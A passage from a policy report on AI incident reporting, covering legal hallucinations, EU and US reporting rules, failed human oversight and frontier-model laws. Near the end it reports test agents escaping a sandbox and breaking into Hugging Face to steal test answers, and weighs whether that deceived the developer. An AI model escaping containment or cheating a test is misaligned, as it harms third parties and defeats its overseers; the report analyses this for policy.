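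Specialist products did not solve the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. If the errors are independent, a lawyer who asks such a tool ten questions has an 84% to 98% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer. Not every hallucination is an invented case, and the products have changed since the tests. Still, anyone selling a tool with such an error rate should expect some customers to include its mistakes in court filings.

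The recent trend gives the design argument some support. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth, but that quarter was unfinished and some decisions may reach him late. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, engineers reduced incidents by changing the product, after years in which fines and training had not visibly done so. Other explanations are possible. Lawyers may have become more careful, and courts have tightened their rules. UNC Law Library mentions one new rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist.

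The decline also supports the argument against a reporting duty, because developers improved their products without one, and Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem. But developers almost certainly knew about his list, since he gave four or five interviews a week during its first six months, and it probably served some of the purpose of a reporting scheme. He could compile it because courts publish their decisions. Outsiders could not compile a similar list of caseworkers' mistakes at a benefits office, which does not publish them.

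A single case can also involve both negligence and bad design. A court can fine the lawyer while a regulator asks the developer why its product presents guesses in the format of precedents. It is harder to draft a reporting duty that covers the bad design without having to settle whether the user was negligent.

### The user's error in the EU's draft guidance

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* discusses the user's part in an incident in two neighbouring paragraphs that are in tension with each other.

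Paragraph 13 defines causation broadly. An incident or malfunction causes a harm, directly or indirectly, if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. In one of the Commission's examples, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis after an incorrect image analysis. In another, a lender denies a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant. A third is almost a textbook case of overreliance, in which a doctor misses an otherwise easily identified condition because a system rated the patient as low risk.

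Paragraph 14 limits the duty to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users".

If that exclusion covered every user error, paragraph 14 would exclude much of what paragraph 13 includes, because the doctor who missed the obvious condition certainly made an error. The two paragraphs are consistent only if "unexpected" is read literally. The exclusion would then cover a clerk who types in another patient's blood results, or a school that uses a recruitment filter to pick its football team. It would not cover a user who believes the output, as users commonly do.

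Accepting a wrong output is often not misuse. The fraud tool exists to produce flags for caseworkers to act on, so a caseworker who acts on a wrong one has used it for its intended purpose. It becomes misuse if the instructions require an independent check and she skips it. But the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, and skipping a tedious check surely qualifies. Article 14 of the Act also requires that the people supervising a high-risk system be able to keep in mind the tendency to over-rely on its output, which it calls "automation bias". A developer would therefore have trouble calling such an error unexpected.

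The draft does not specify whose expectations count. If the test is what a particular developer expected, a developer that never studies its users could find anything they do unexpected. A better test would be what a competent developer would have expected. Without it, developers could also write "verify every output" in the manual and call it wrong use whenever a customer accepts an output unchecked. Counting these cases would help an authority apply the test, because a developer may not expect the first accepted error but has no reason to be surprised by the hundredth.

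The benefits office case seems to satisfy paragraph 13. Wrong flags led caseworkers to make wrong decisions, just as the wrong credit flag led the lender to make one, and most of the 190 households would presumably have kept their payments without the flags. Paragraph 14 does not obviously exclude the case either. The caseworkers used the tool for its intended purpose, and they confirmed 95% of its wrong flags over a year, so another confirmation can't be unexpected. The caseworkers' role in the decisions is therefore a weak reason not to report the case. It is still doubtful whether a misclassification within the documented error rate is an "incident", and whether 190 households are "large scale".

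The draft covers underreliance less well. If a nurse ignores a correct alarm, the system has worked correctly, so there is no incident or malfunction to begin the causal chain. That might change if the system had given 40 false alarms earlier that night, because those were misclassifications and one could argue that she would have responded to the real alarm without them. None of the Commission's examples covers this case, though the wording of paragraph 13 seems to allow it.

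### Use error in medical-device law

Two of the four examples of indirect harm in the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 involve doctors, and these are its clearest cases of overreliance. But Article 73(10) leaves most harm from medical devices to the device rules, so if the software counts as a medical device, these cases would not normally lead to a report under Article 73.

The device rules treat the user differently, because their definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features". A use error is a user's action, or failure to act, that produces a result the manufacturer did not intend. Suppose an infusion pump shows a decimal point so faintly that a nurse reads 5.0 as 50 and gives ten times the dose. The pump delivered what she entered, but her mistake is still an incident if the display caused it, and the manufacturer can't dismiss it merely because she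 entered the dose.

The same idea could apply to the fraud tool. If a caseworker can confirm a flag with one click but must write a 300-word justification to overturn it, the design pushes her towards confirming and is part of the cause when she confirms a wrong flag. If both choices take one click and she confirms wrong flags because she has too many files, the cause is her workload, and the office is more responsible than the developer.

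This rule has the advantage of covering human mistakes without requiring a malfunction or making carelessness reportable in itself. Its weakness is the phrase "due to", because someone has to decide that the design contributed before the event counts. The manufacturer usually makes that assessment first, and it has an interest in blaming the user instead, for example by concluding that a nurse was tired. It is also unclear what "ergonomic features" covers. The term fits buttons and displays well enough, but a chatbot misleads people mainly through confident prose, which a manufacturer could reasonably argue is not an ergonomic feature.

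### The American crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, requires crash reports regardless of fault. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), listed manufacturers and operators must report a crash on a public road if the vehicle's automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, and if the consequences reach a certain threshold. This version took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April.

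The thresholds differ for two kinds of automation. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully attentive. Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) can do all the driving in at least some circumstances.

| What happens in the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
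| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag inflates | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage only, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the vehicle hit something or crashed alone | No report | 15th of the next month |

The rules for Level 2 are the most relevant to overreliance. Suppose a driver switches on the assistance, looks at his phone and hits a cyclist. The manufacturer must report the crash whether the system failed to see the cyclist, the driver should have braked, or the cyclist rode through a red light. NHTSA can work out the cause later. Under the 30-second window, a system that hands control back one second before impact still counts as engaged, so the manufacturer can't avoid reporting the crash that way. The system also counts as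 engaged if the driver tried to switch it on, even if the vehicle rejected the attempt.

The reporting period starts when the company receives notice from any source, including a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. Under Article 73, by contrast, a developer must first establish at least a likely causal link.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe a narrower trigger in the agency's older early-warning rules, which required manufacturers to report a death only when a third party claimed or alleged a defect. The reports came quarterly and did not identify vehicles with automation. If everyone assumed the driver was to blame, nobody made a claim and the death went unreported, even if the same vehicle model had misled a dozen other drivers in the same way. An AI reporting rule triggered only by malfunctions would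 probably also miss incidents blamed on the user.

#### The 2025 changes

The amendment made the order easier to follow. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes instead of one. The one-day deadline had meant keeping staff on call at weekends, while NHTSA's own follow-up often began several days later. A company no longer has to report a crash that another company has reported unless it has different information, and a company with nothing to report no longer has to file a monthly form to say so. NHTSA also dropped towing as a reason to report Level 2 crashes and introduced the $1,000 threshold.

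NHTSA now estimates the annual reporting burden at 19,208 hours, down 39% from 31,319, although part of the difference reflects better estimates and companies' greater experience. It reduced the burden without adding a test of fault. This suggests that the number of reports can stay manageable even when companies must report incidents regardless of fault, because higher thresholds and longer deadlines can also reduce the work.

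#### What a trigger without fault gains and loses

The main benefit of reporting is that it can reveal patterns in crashes that look like individual human failures. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes, each with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes vehicles that changed lanes into the path of others, failed to slow for stopped traffic and hit stationary objects. In each case, one could have blamed the monitor for not intervening. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because its software could change lanes without yielding. Avride is on the order's list of reporting companies, though NHTSA may have learned of some of the crashes in other ways.

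A reporting trigger that doesn't depend on fault is also easier to apply. A company can check whether the automation was on and whether an air bag inflated without accusing its customer or admitting a defect. That probably makes honest reporting easier, and it lets the regulator collect cases of overreliance without defining the term.

The drawback is that many of the reports are irrelevant. If a van hits a car that is waiting at a red light with driver assistance switched on, and an air bag inflates, the car's manufacturer must report the crash even though the software did nothing to cause it. The reports also invite unfair comparisons between companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to state how many vehicles they have on the road or how far these travel, so a company with more crashes may just have more cars. A manufacturer whose vehicles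 transmit detailed data will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them.

A report also does not establish that anyone relied too much on the system. To determine that, NHTSA still needs the vehicle's data and an account of what the driver was doing. The order also captures almost none of one form of underreliance, because a crash that driver assistance would have prevented is not reportable if the driver never tried to switch it on.

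### Applying the crash trigger to office software

The crash order works because a crash is hard to miss and the vehicle often records whether the automation was on. Other uses of AI rarely produce both an obvious incident and a record of whether the AI was in use.

For invented citations, the reportable event would be a court's finding that a cited case does not exist. The filer would have to state which AI tool, if any, helped write the brief. The court could send both facts to a central register without deciding whether the filer was negligent, and developers would learn which errors came from their tools. The workload would be small, since Charlotin logged only about five cases a day worldwide even in the busiest quarter of 2026.

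The benefits office is a harder case. Its files show which claims the tool flagged, so the equivalent of "automation engaged" is easy to establish. But 1,990 households lost their payments after a flag, and for 1,800 of them the decision was correct. Reporting every stopped payment would make the 190 wrong decisions hard to find, so the reportable event would have to be a stopped payment that an appeal or audit later found to be wrong. Nobody would then have to prove that a caseworker was careless or that the tool was defective, but reporting would depend heavily on people's willingness to appeal. If only 20 of the 190 households appealed and won, and nobody audited the rest, the regulator would receive 20 reports, and an office that discouraged appeals would look safer than one that invited them.

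## When human supervision fails in the organisation using AI

An appeal exposes a wrong decision only after a household has lost its payment. The benefits office's own records had already shown that caseworkers rarely overturned a flag, which was a sign of a probable oversight lapse. Such lapses can last for months before anyone proves harm, and people disagree about whether the organisation should have to report them in the meantime.

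### What supervision requires

Supervision works only if somebody can notice a bad output and act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. In practice, a supervisor has to know the job well enough to recognise a mistake, see the evidence behind the output, have time to read it, and have the authority to overrule the system or switch it off. For example, an experienced caseworker with all the evidence is still a poor safeguard if she has only three minutes per file.

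An organisation can easily give staff formal authority to override an AI system but withhold it in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not hurt the careers of staff who have throughput targets. If a benefits office ranks caseworkers by files closed per week, and an override takes an hour longer than a confirmation, every override lowers the caseworker's ranking.

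The EU AI Act divides responsibility for supervision between developers and deployers. Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as amended in July 2026, mostly concerns design. The developer of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A similar rule might have spared the Atlanta man his ten days in jail. The EU requirement does not apply to police, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

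Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows that this list does not mention time, though "support" may include it, and that the article sets no maximum caseload. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. By the end of the year, an office that kept only the minimum would have deleted half the records showing that its caseworkers overturned 10 of 2,000 flags.

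Article 26 also contains two reporting duties. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The second duty applies even if no harm has occurred: if a deployer has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must notify the authority and the developer or distributor, and stop using the system.

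The words "according to its instructions" leave a gap. If the fraud tool's manual requires an independent check of every flag and the caseworkers skip it, the risk comes from ignoring the manual, so the office can argue that it has nothing to notify. A deployer that supervises badly may have a weaker duty to report than one that follows the manual and still finds a problem. The deployer that supervises badly has probably broken the Act's supervision rules, but neither article obliges it to tell anyone. These duties have not started yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, they begin on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules.

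### One person's slip or the organisation's lapse

A caseworker who misreads a date and so confirms a wrong flag has made a slip, and even good supervision lets some slips through. The organisation is at fault if nobody had the job of checking, if reviewers had more files than anyone could read, or if the system raised alarms for weeks and nobody responded. A duty to report every slip would overwhelm the authority with reports. An organisational lapse is a better candidate for reporting because it will keep producing errors until somebody corrects it.

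The staff roster can often show which it was. Suppose a careful review of a fraud flag takes two hours. The office's 2,000 flags a year then need 4,000 hours, or two and a half full-time caseworkers at 1,600 hours each. If the office assigns only one, she has 48 minutes per file, however diligent she is. As *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) puts it, review becomes nominal once there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle.

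The spread of errors across staff is also informative. Suppose instead that ten caseworkers shared the work equally, so that each saw 20 of the 200 wrong flags, and together they caught 10. Even if one caseworker caught all 10, she still missed half of the wrong flags she saw, and the other nine missed all of theirs, so retraining one careless employee would not have fixed the problem.

Organisations may still blame the individual because their name is on the decision. *Flow-by-Flow* cites the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility without having meaningful control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions.

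### The Tempe crash

A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows how individual and organisational failures can combine. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber had developed the system and was also using it on public roads.

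The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

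The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take control. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, which left the operator as the last safeguard. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements.

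The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

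The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a person monitors a system that seldom fails. The NTSB notes that better automation makes complacency worse, because the person monitoring has less reason to expect a failure. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

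Uber could have noticed the problem, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. But supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so after a report of a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber kept records only of the checks that found an infraction, so the 18 could have come from 20 checks or 2,000, and nobody can calculate the violation rate. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed footage of this operator before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

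About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in its test cars. A new tablet had simplified logging events, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second person and installed cameras that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

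Under NHTSA's current crash order, Uber would have to report the death within five days, but it would not have to report the 18 phone violations or the removal of the second operator. A definition of an incident that requires actual harm would also exclude these, although an authority could have acted on either before anyone died.

### The Minab strike and the military exemption

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because a camera had filmed the operator, and the public knows their findings because an independent agency published them. In war, there may be no such recording or published investigation. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings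 and over-reliance on AI. Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams may have worked in parallel and some may have reviewed their targets in advance.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since officers can ignore a warning while the software works as intended. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell whether supervision failed or the intelligence was wrong in a way no reviewer could have noticed.

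Whether the public learns what happened in the strike depends on military investigators, legislators and the press, not on civil reporting rules. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and NHTSA's order applies to crashes on public roads. The OECD's definition covers the strike if an AI system contributed to it, but does not oblige anybody to report it.

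### Making a lapse visible

An organisation needs some measure of its supervision before it can report that supervision has failed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes several for people who review AI output in software security, including review time, overrides and the share of planted faults they catch. These would work in many other offices, which could also count unanswered alarms.

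| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Outputs that reviewers reject, divided by all outputs they review | An accurate tool also produces a low rate |
| Time per decision | Median review time, compared with the time a competent review needs | A slow reviewer may still not read the file |
| Catch rate | Known or planted errors that reviewers stop, divided by all such errors | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
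| Unanswered alarms | Alarms without a recorded response, divided by all alarms | Staff can dismiss an alarm without reading it |

The override rate is the easiest of these to misread, because it depends on how often the tool is wrong as well as how often caseworkers catch its errors. The benefits office's caseworkers overturned 10 of 2,000 flags, or 0.5%. A second office with a much better tool could have the same low rate even if its caseworkers caught every error.

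| | Benefits office | Office with a better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong flags overturned | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate | 5% | 100% |

The two offices have the same override rate, although one misses almost every error and the other misses none. A high override rate is also inconclusive. A caseworker who overturned one flag in ten at random would match the tool's error rate, but over 2,000 flags she would clear only about 20 of the 200 innocent households, along with about 180 fraudulent ones.

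Ghanem therefore compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with known errors is not reviewing its outputs. That holds only if the operator has handled enough cases. If a tool errs once in 10,000 outputs, a diligent reviewer of 500 files will probably never see an error. At the benefits office, the caseworkers cannot have caught more than 5% of the expected wrong flags, even if every override was correct. However, this figure depends on the documented error rate, which the developer may have measured on claimants who differ from this office's.

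Planted errors avoid that problem. The office adds claims it knows to be innocent to the queue, flags them as fraud, and counts how many of those flags caseworkers catch. A few are enough to expose a bad failure across the office. If caseworkers caught half of all wrong flags, the chance that they would catch no more than one of 20 planted flags would be about one in 50,000. But twenty files spread across a team reveal little about any individual. Ghanem also recommends planted errors to keep reviewers vigilant, because they give people who monitor a reliable system something to find.

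An organisation that tests caseworkers with planted claims has to make sure that these claims do not stop a real family's payment. The files also have to look real, or caseworkers will learn to recognise the test instead of the errors. This method suits some work better than others. Uber used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians in training, but it could hardly have sent them across a public road at night to check whether its operators were watching. Reviewing the camera footage would have been simpler and safer.

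*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests checking for rubber-stamping by auditing a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the AI. If a second caseworker carefully rechecked 100 of the benefits office's 1,990 confirmed claims, she would find nine or ten wrong ones on average. This takes longer than calculating an override rate, but it uses real cases, and the office can correct the errors it finds for households in the sample.

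Software can automatically log the other two indicators, review time and unanswered alarms. A median review time of 40 seconds for a 30-page file is strong evidence that nobody is reading it, though a median of 40 minutes doesn't prove that someone is. Unanswered alarms are hard to interpret without the number of false ones. A ward that ignores 90 alarms in 100 may have a supervision problem, or its device may give too many false alarms.

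*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. If the benefits office did this, "a caseworker reviews every flag" would become "caseworkers stop 5% of wrong flags", and the tool would be very unlikely to be approved on that basis.

### How refineries record failed safeguards

Oil refineries have a similar problem, because disasters are rare and a safeguard can deteriorate for years without causing one. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, issued a standard set of safety indicators, drawing on definitions that CCPS, an American centre for chemical process safety, had published in 2007. Keim, testifying for API before the US Chemical Safety Board, said one reason for the standard was that excellent statistics on personal injuries are no indication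 of process safety. For example, a refinery may have no injuries all year while one of its relief valves is rusted shut.

The current edition, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, has four tiers. The first two cover leaks, and the other two cover weaknesses that could lead to a leak. In a slide presentation, API gives examples of the third tier, including excursions beyond safe operating limits, failed inspections and demands on safety systems. The benefits-office column below is one possible adaptation.

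| Tier | Refinery | Benefits office | Intended audience in API's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leak with greater consequences | Many households wrongly lose payments | Public |
| 2 | Leak with lesser consequences | A few households wrongly lose payments | Public |
| 3 | Challenge to a safety system | A caseworker stops a wrong flag, planted errors get through, or caseloads exceed the limit | The facility |
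| 4 | Weak operating discipline or management | Overdue training or unfilled reviewer posts | The facility |

A demand on a safety system counts in Tier 3 even if the system works, because it shows the plant needed protection. By the same logic, the office should record its 10 rescued claims as well as its 190 failures. There is some evidence that companies find such records useful. A survey by AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, found that near-miss reports and challenges to safety systems were among the indicators that did most to improve performance, though it described the industry as still experimenting.

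API's scheme is a weaker precedent for mandatory reporting than it first appears, because only Tiers 1 and 2 are meant for nationwide public reporting. Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use at each facility, and Keim's slides show that companies define these indicators themselves. Requiring a benefits office to report oversight lapses to an authority would therefore go further than what API asks of refineries.

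The practice is also harder to apply to human review. An instrument can record that a relief valve opened, but the log entry is the same whether a caseworker confirms a wrong flag or a correct one. The organisation therefore has to look for these failures by planting errors or running audits. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries build near-miss surveillance into their detection systems and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Workload limits are also more arbitrary than equipment limits, because nobody can calculate how many files a caseworker can review before they stop thinking about each one, the way an engineer can calculate the pressure at which a vessel will burst.

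Even so, a deployer can adopt the most useful part of the practice, which is to set a limit in advance and record every time the organisation exceeds it. Uber, for example, could have decided how many of its camera recordings to check each week and how many phone violations would stop the testing.

### Whether to report a lapse that has harmed nobody

The case for reporting is strongest when a lapse lasts long and its victims are unlikely to complain. Uber's cars ran with a single operator for about five months, so an annual audit could have missed the whole period. The 190 households did not know about the tool, so if organisations had to report only proven harm, their cases would be reported late or never.

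The obvious objection to reporting poor supervision as an incident is that audits are meant to catch it. Poor supervision is an ongoing condition, often with no start date or identifiable victim, so calling it an incident stretches the word. It would also make the statistics hard to interpret, because the database would count an understaffed office alongside a death in Tempe.

Human supervision is hard to audit, however. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways of testing it. A checklist is cheap, but it may show only that the reviewer has attended a course and that there is a stop button. An experiment can show whether reviewers catch errors, but it takes money and expertise, and its results may not apply to other workplaces. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass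 as compliant.

This also weakens the case for a broad reporting duty. If a trained auditor struggles to decide whether oversight is effective, a manager can't be expected to know when oversight in her office has become ineffective enough to report, and it would be unfair to fine her for guessing wrong. So the trigger for reporting would have to be something she can count. Langer and colleagues also leave open whether evidence of non-compliance should trigger a fresh assessment. A report could supply that evidence and help an authority decide which offices to audit first.

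A more serious difficulty is that a reporting duty could discourage testing. An office that plants errors and finds that its caseworkers catch 5% of them would have to report itself, possibly for breaking Article 26, but would have nothing to report if it had never tested them. The duty would therefore have to require testing too, and it would work better if an honest report did not automatically lead to a fine.

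A narrow duty to report oversight lapses seems worth having for high-risk uses. Before using the system, each deployer would set a maximum caseload and a minimum catch rate and show these limits to the authority, so that they are not absurdly lenient. It would then test itself every quarter and send a notice only if a required reviewer was missing or the results fell outside the limits. The authority would file these notices separately from incidents, and the remaining indicators would stay inside the organisation, as they do in refineries. At two hours per file, reviewing 20 planted claims a quarter would take the benefits office 160 hours a year, 4% of the 4,000 hours it needs to review its real flags.

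If errors were spread evenly over the year, the office would have had about 500 flags by the end of March. About 50 would have been wrong, and caseworkers would have overturned two or three of those. If the minimum catch rate had been, say, 50%, the office would have had to send a notice in April, when about 48 households had lost their payments. The other 142 lost theirs later in the year.

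## When a developer loses oversight of its own models

A new AI model is hard to supervise during testing because it can take many steps by itself. In 2026, several companies learned that their models had gone outside a test and acted on other people's systems. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have reporting rules for developers of the most capable models, but those rules define most reportable incidents by death, injury or very large damage. The models' actions seem to have caused none of these.

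### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, and switched off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in its public products. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Apparently nobody had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

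The incident involved both model misbehaviour and a faulty test set-up. The agents cheated and harmed a third party, but the sandbox also failed to contain them, and OpenAI had removed the filters on purpose. The staff's role is harder to judge. Hugging Face went public first, but that doesn't show who noticed first. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would need to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how long the breach lasted before anyone detected it, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company.

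OpenAI later published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, investigate. METR published its account on 26 August. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of such incidents yielded concrete lessons about building safer systems, but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. OpenAI could also have refused an outside investigation.

### California's four categories

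California's law, SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to report "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories:

| Category | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
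| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement. Yet if a foreign spy stole the weights of the world's strongest model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be reportable under the first category.

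In the second category, the harm must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault without meaningful human supervision. The third category has no minimum severity of injury but excludes property damage. A loss of control that broke one person's wrist would therefore qualify, while one that cost businesses $900 million probably would not. The law also doesn't define "loss of control".

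The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena go through its elements:

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
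- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. It had apparently not planned for an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy. Almost any gain in capability adds some risk, and a break-in with modest costs is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

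Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials also placed the incident below the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of vetoing it two years earlier.

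The deception category makes careful companies more likely to owe a report than careless ones. A model has to deceive its developer only if the developer is watching. If a company hardly monitors its tests, a model can escape openly, and the company can argue that no deception took place. A company that monitors closely is more likely to face an attempt at concealment and to catch it.

Arnold and Llerena also object that SB 53 reverses the order of reporting and investigation. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event points to catastrophic risk, until someone has investigated. A report is supposed to prompt that investigation, but under SB 53 the developer must largely know the outcome before it is required to report.

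#### Deadlines and contents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer can probably meet these requirements in half a page, without stating which safeguard failed or who was responsible for monitoring the model.

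The state also receives summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send these summaries, normally every three months, and must publish a framework that covers, among other things, models that circumvent oversight. The state could learn from a summary that a model tends to get around its controls, but the developer conducts the assessment and chooses what to include.

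From January 2027, the emergency office must also publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If officials keep their reading of the threshold, the first edition will leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026. That omission would fit poorly with the law's purpose, which Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trust but Verify* as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. They write that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

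### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with legislators. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's four categories almost word for word, so it has the same gaps.

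The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, and the clock starts earlier, when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't wait to finish an internal investigation before reporting. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Those penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, although smaller developers also have to report. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella.

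*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that Illinois has passed a law with essentially the same definition and a 72-hour deadline. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold. New York and Illinois will therefore require faster reports than California, but about the same few events.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

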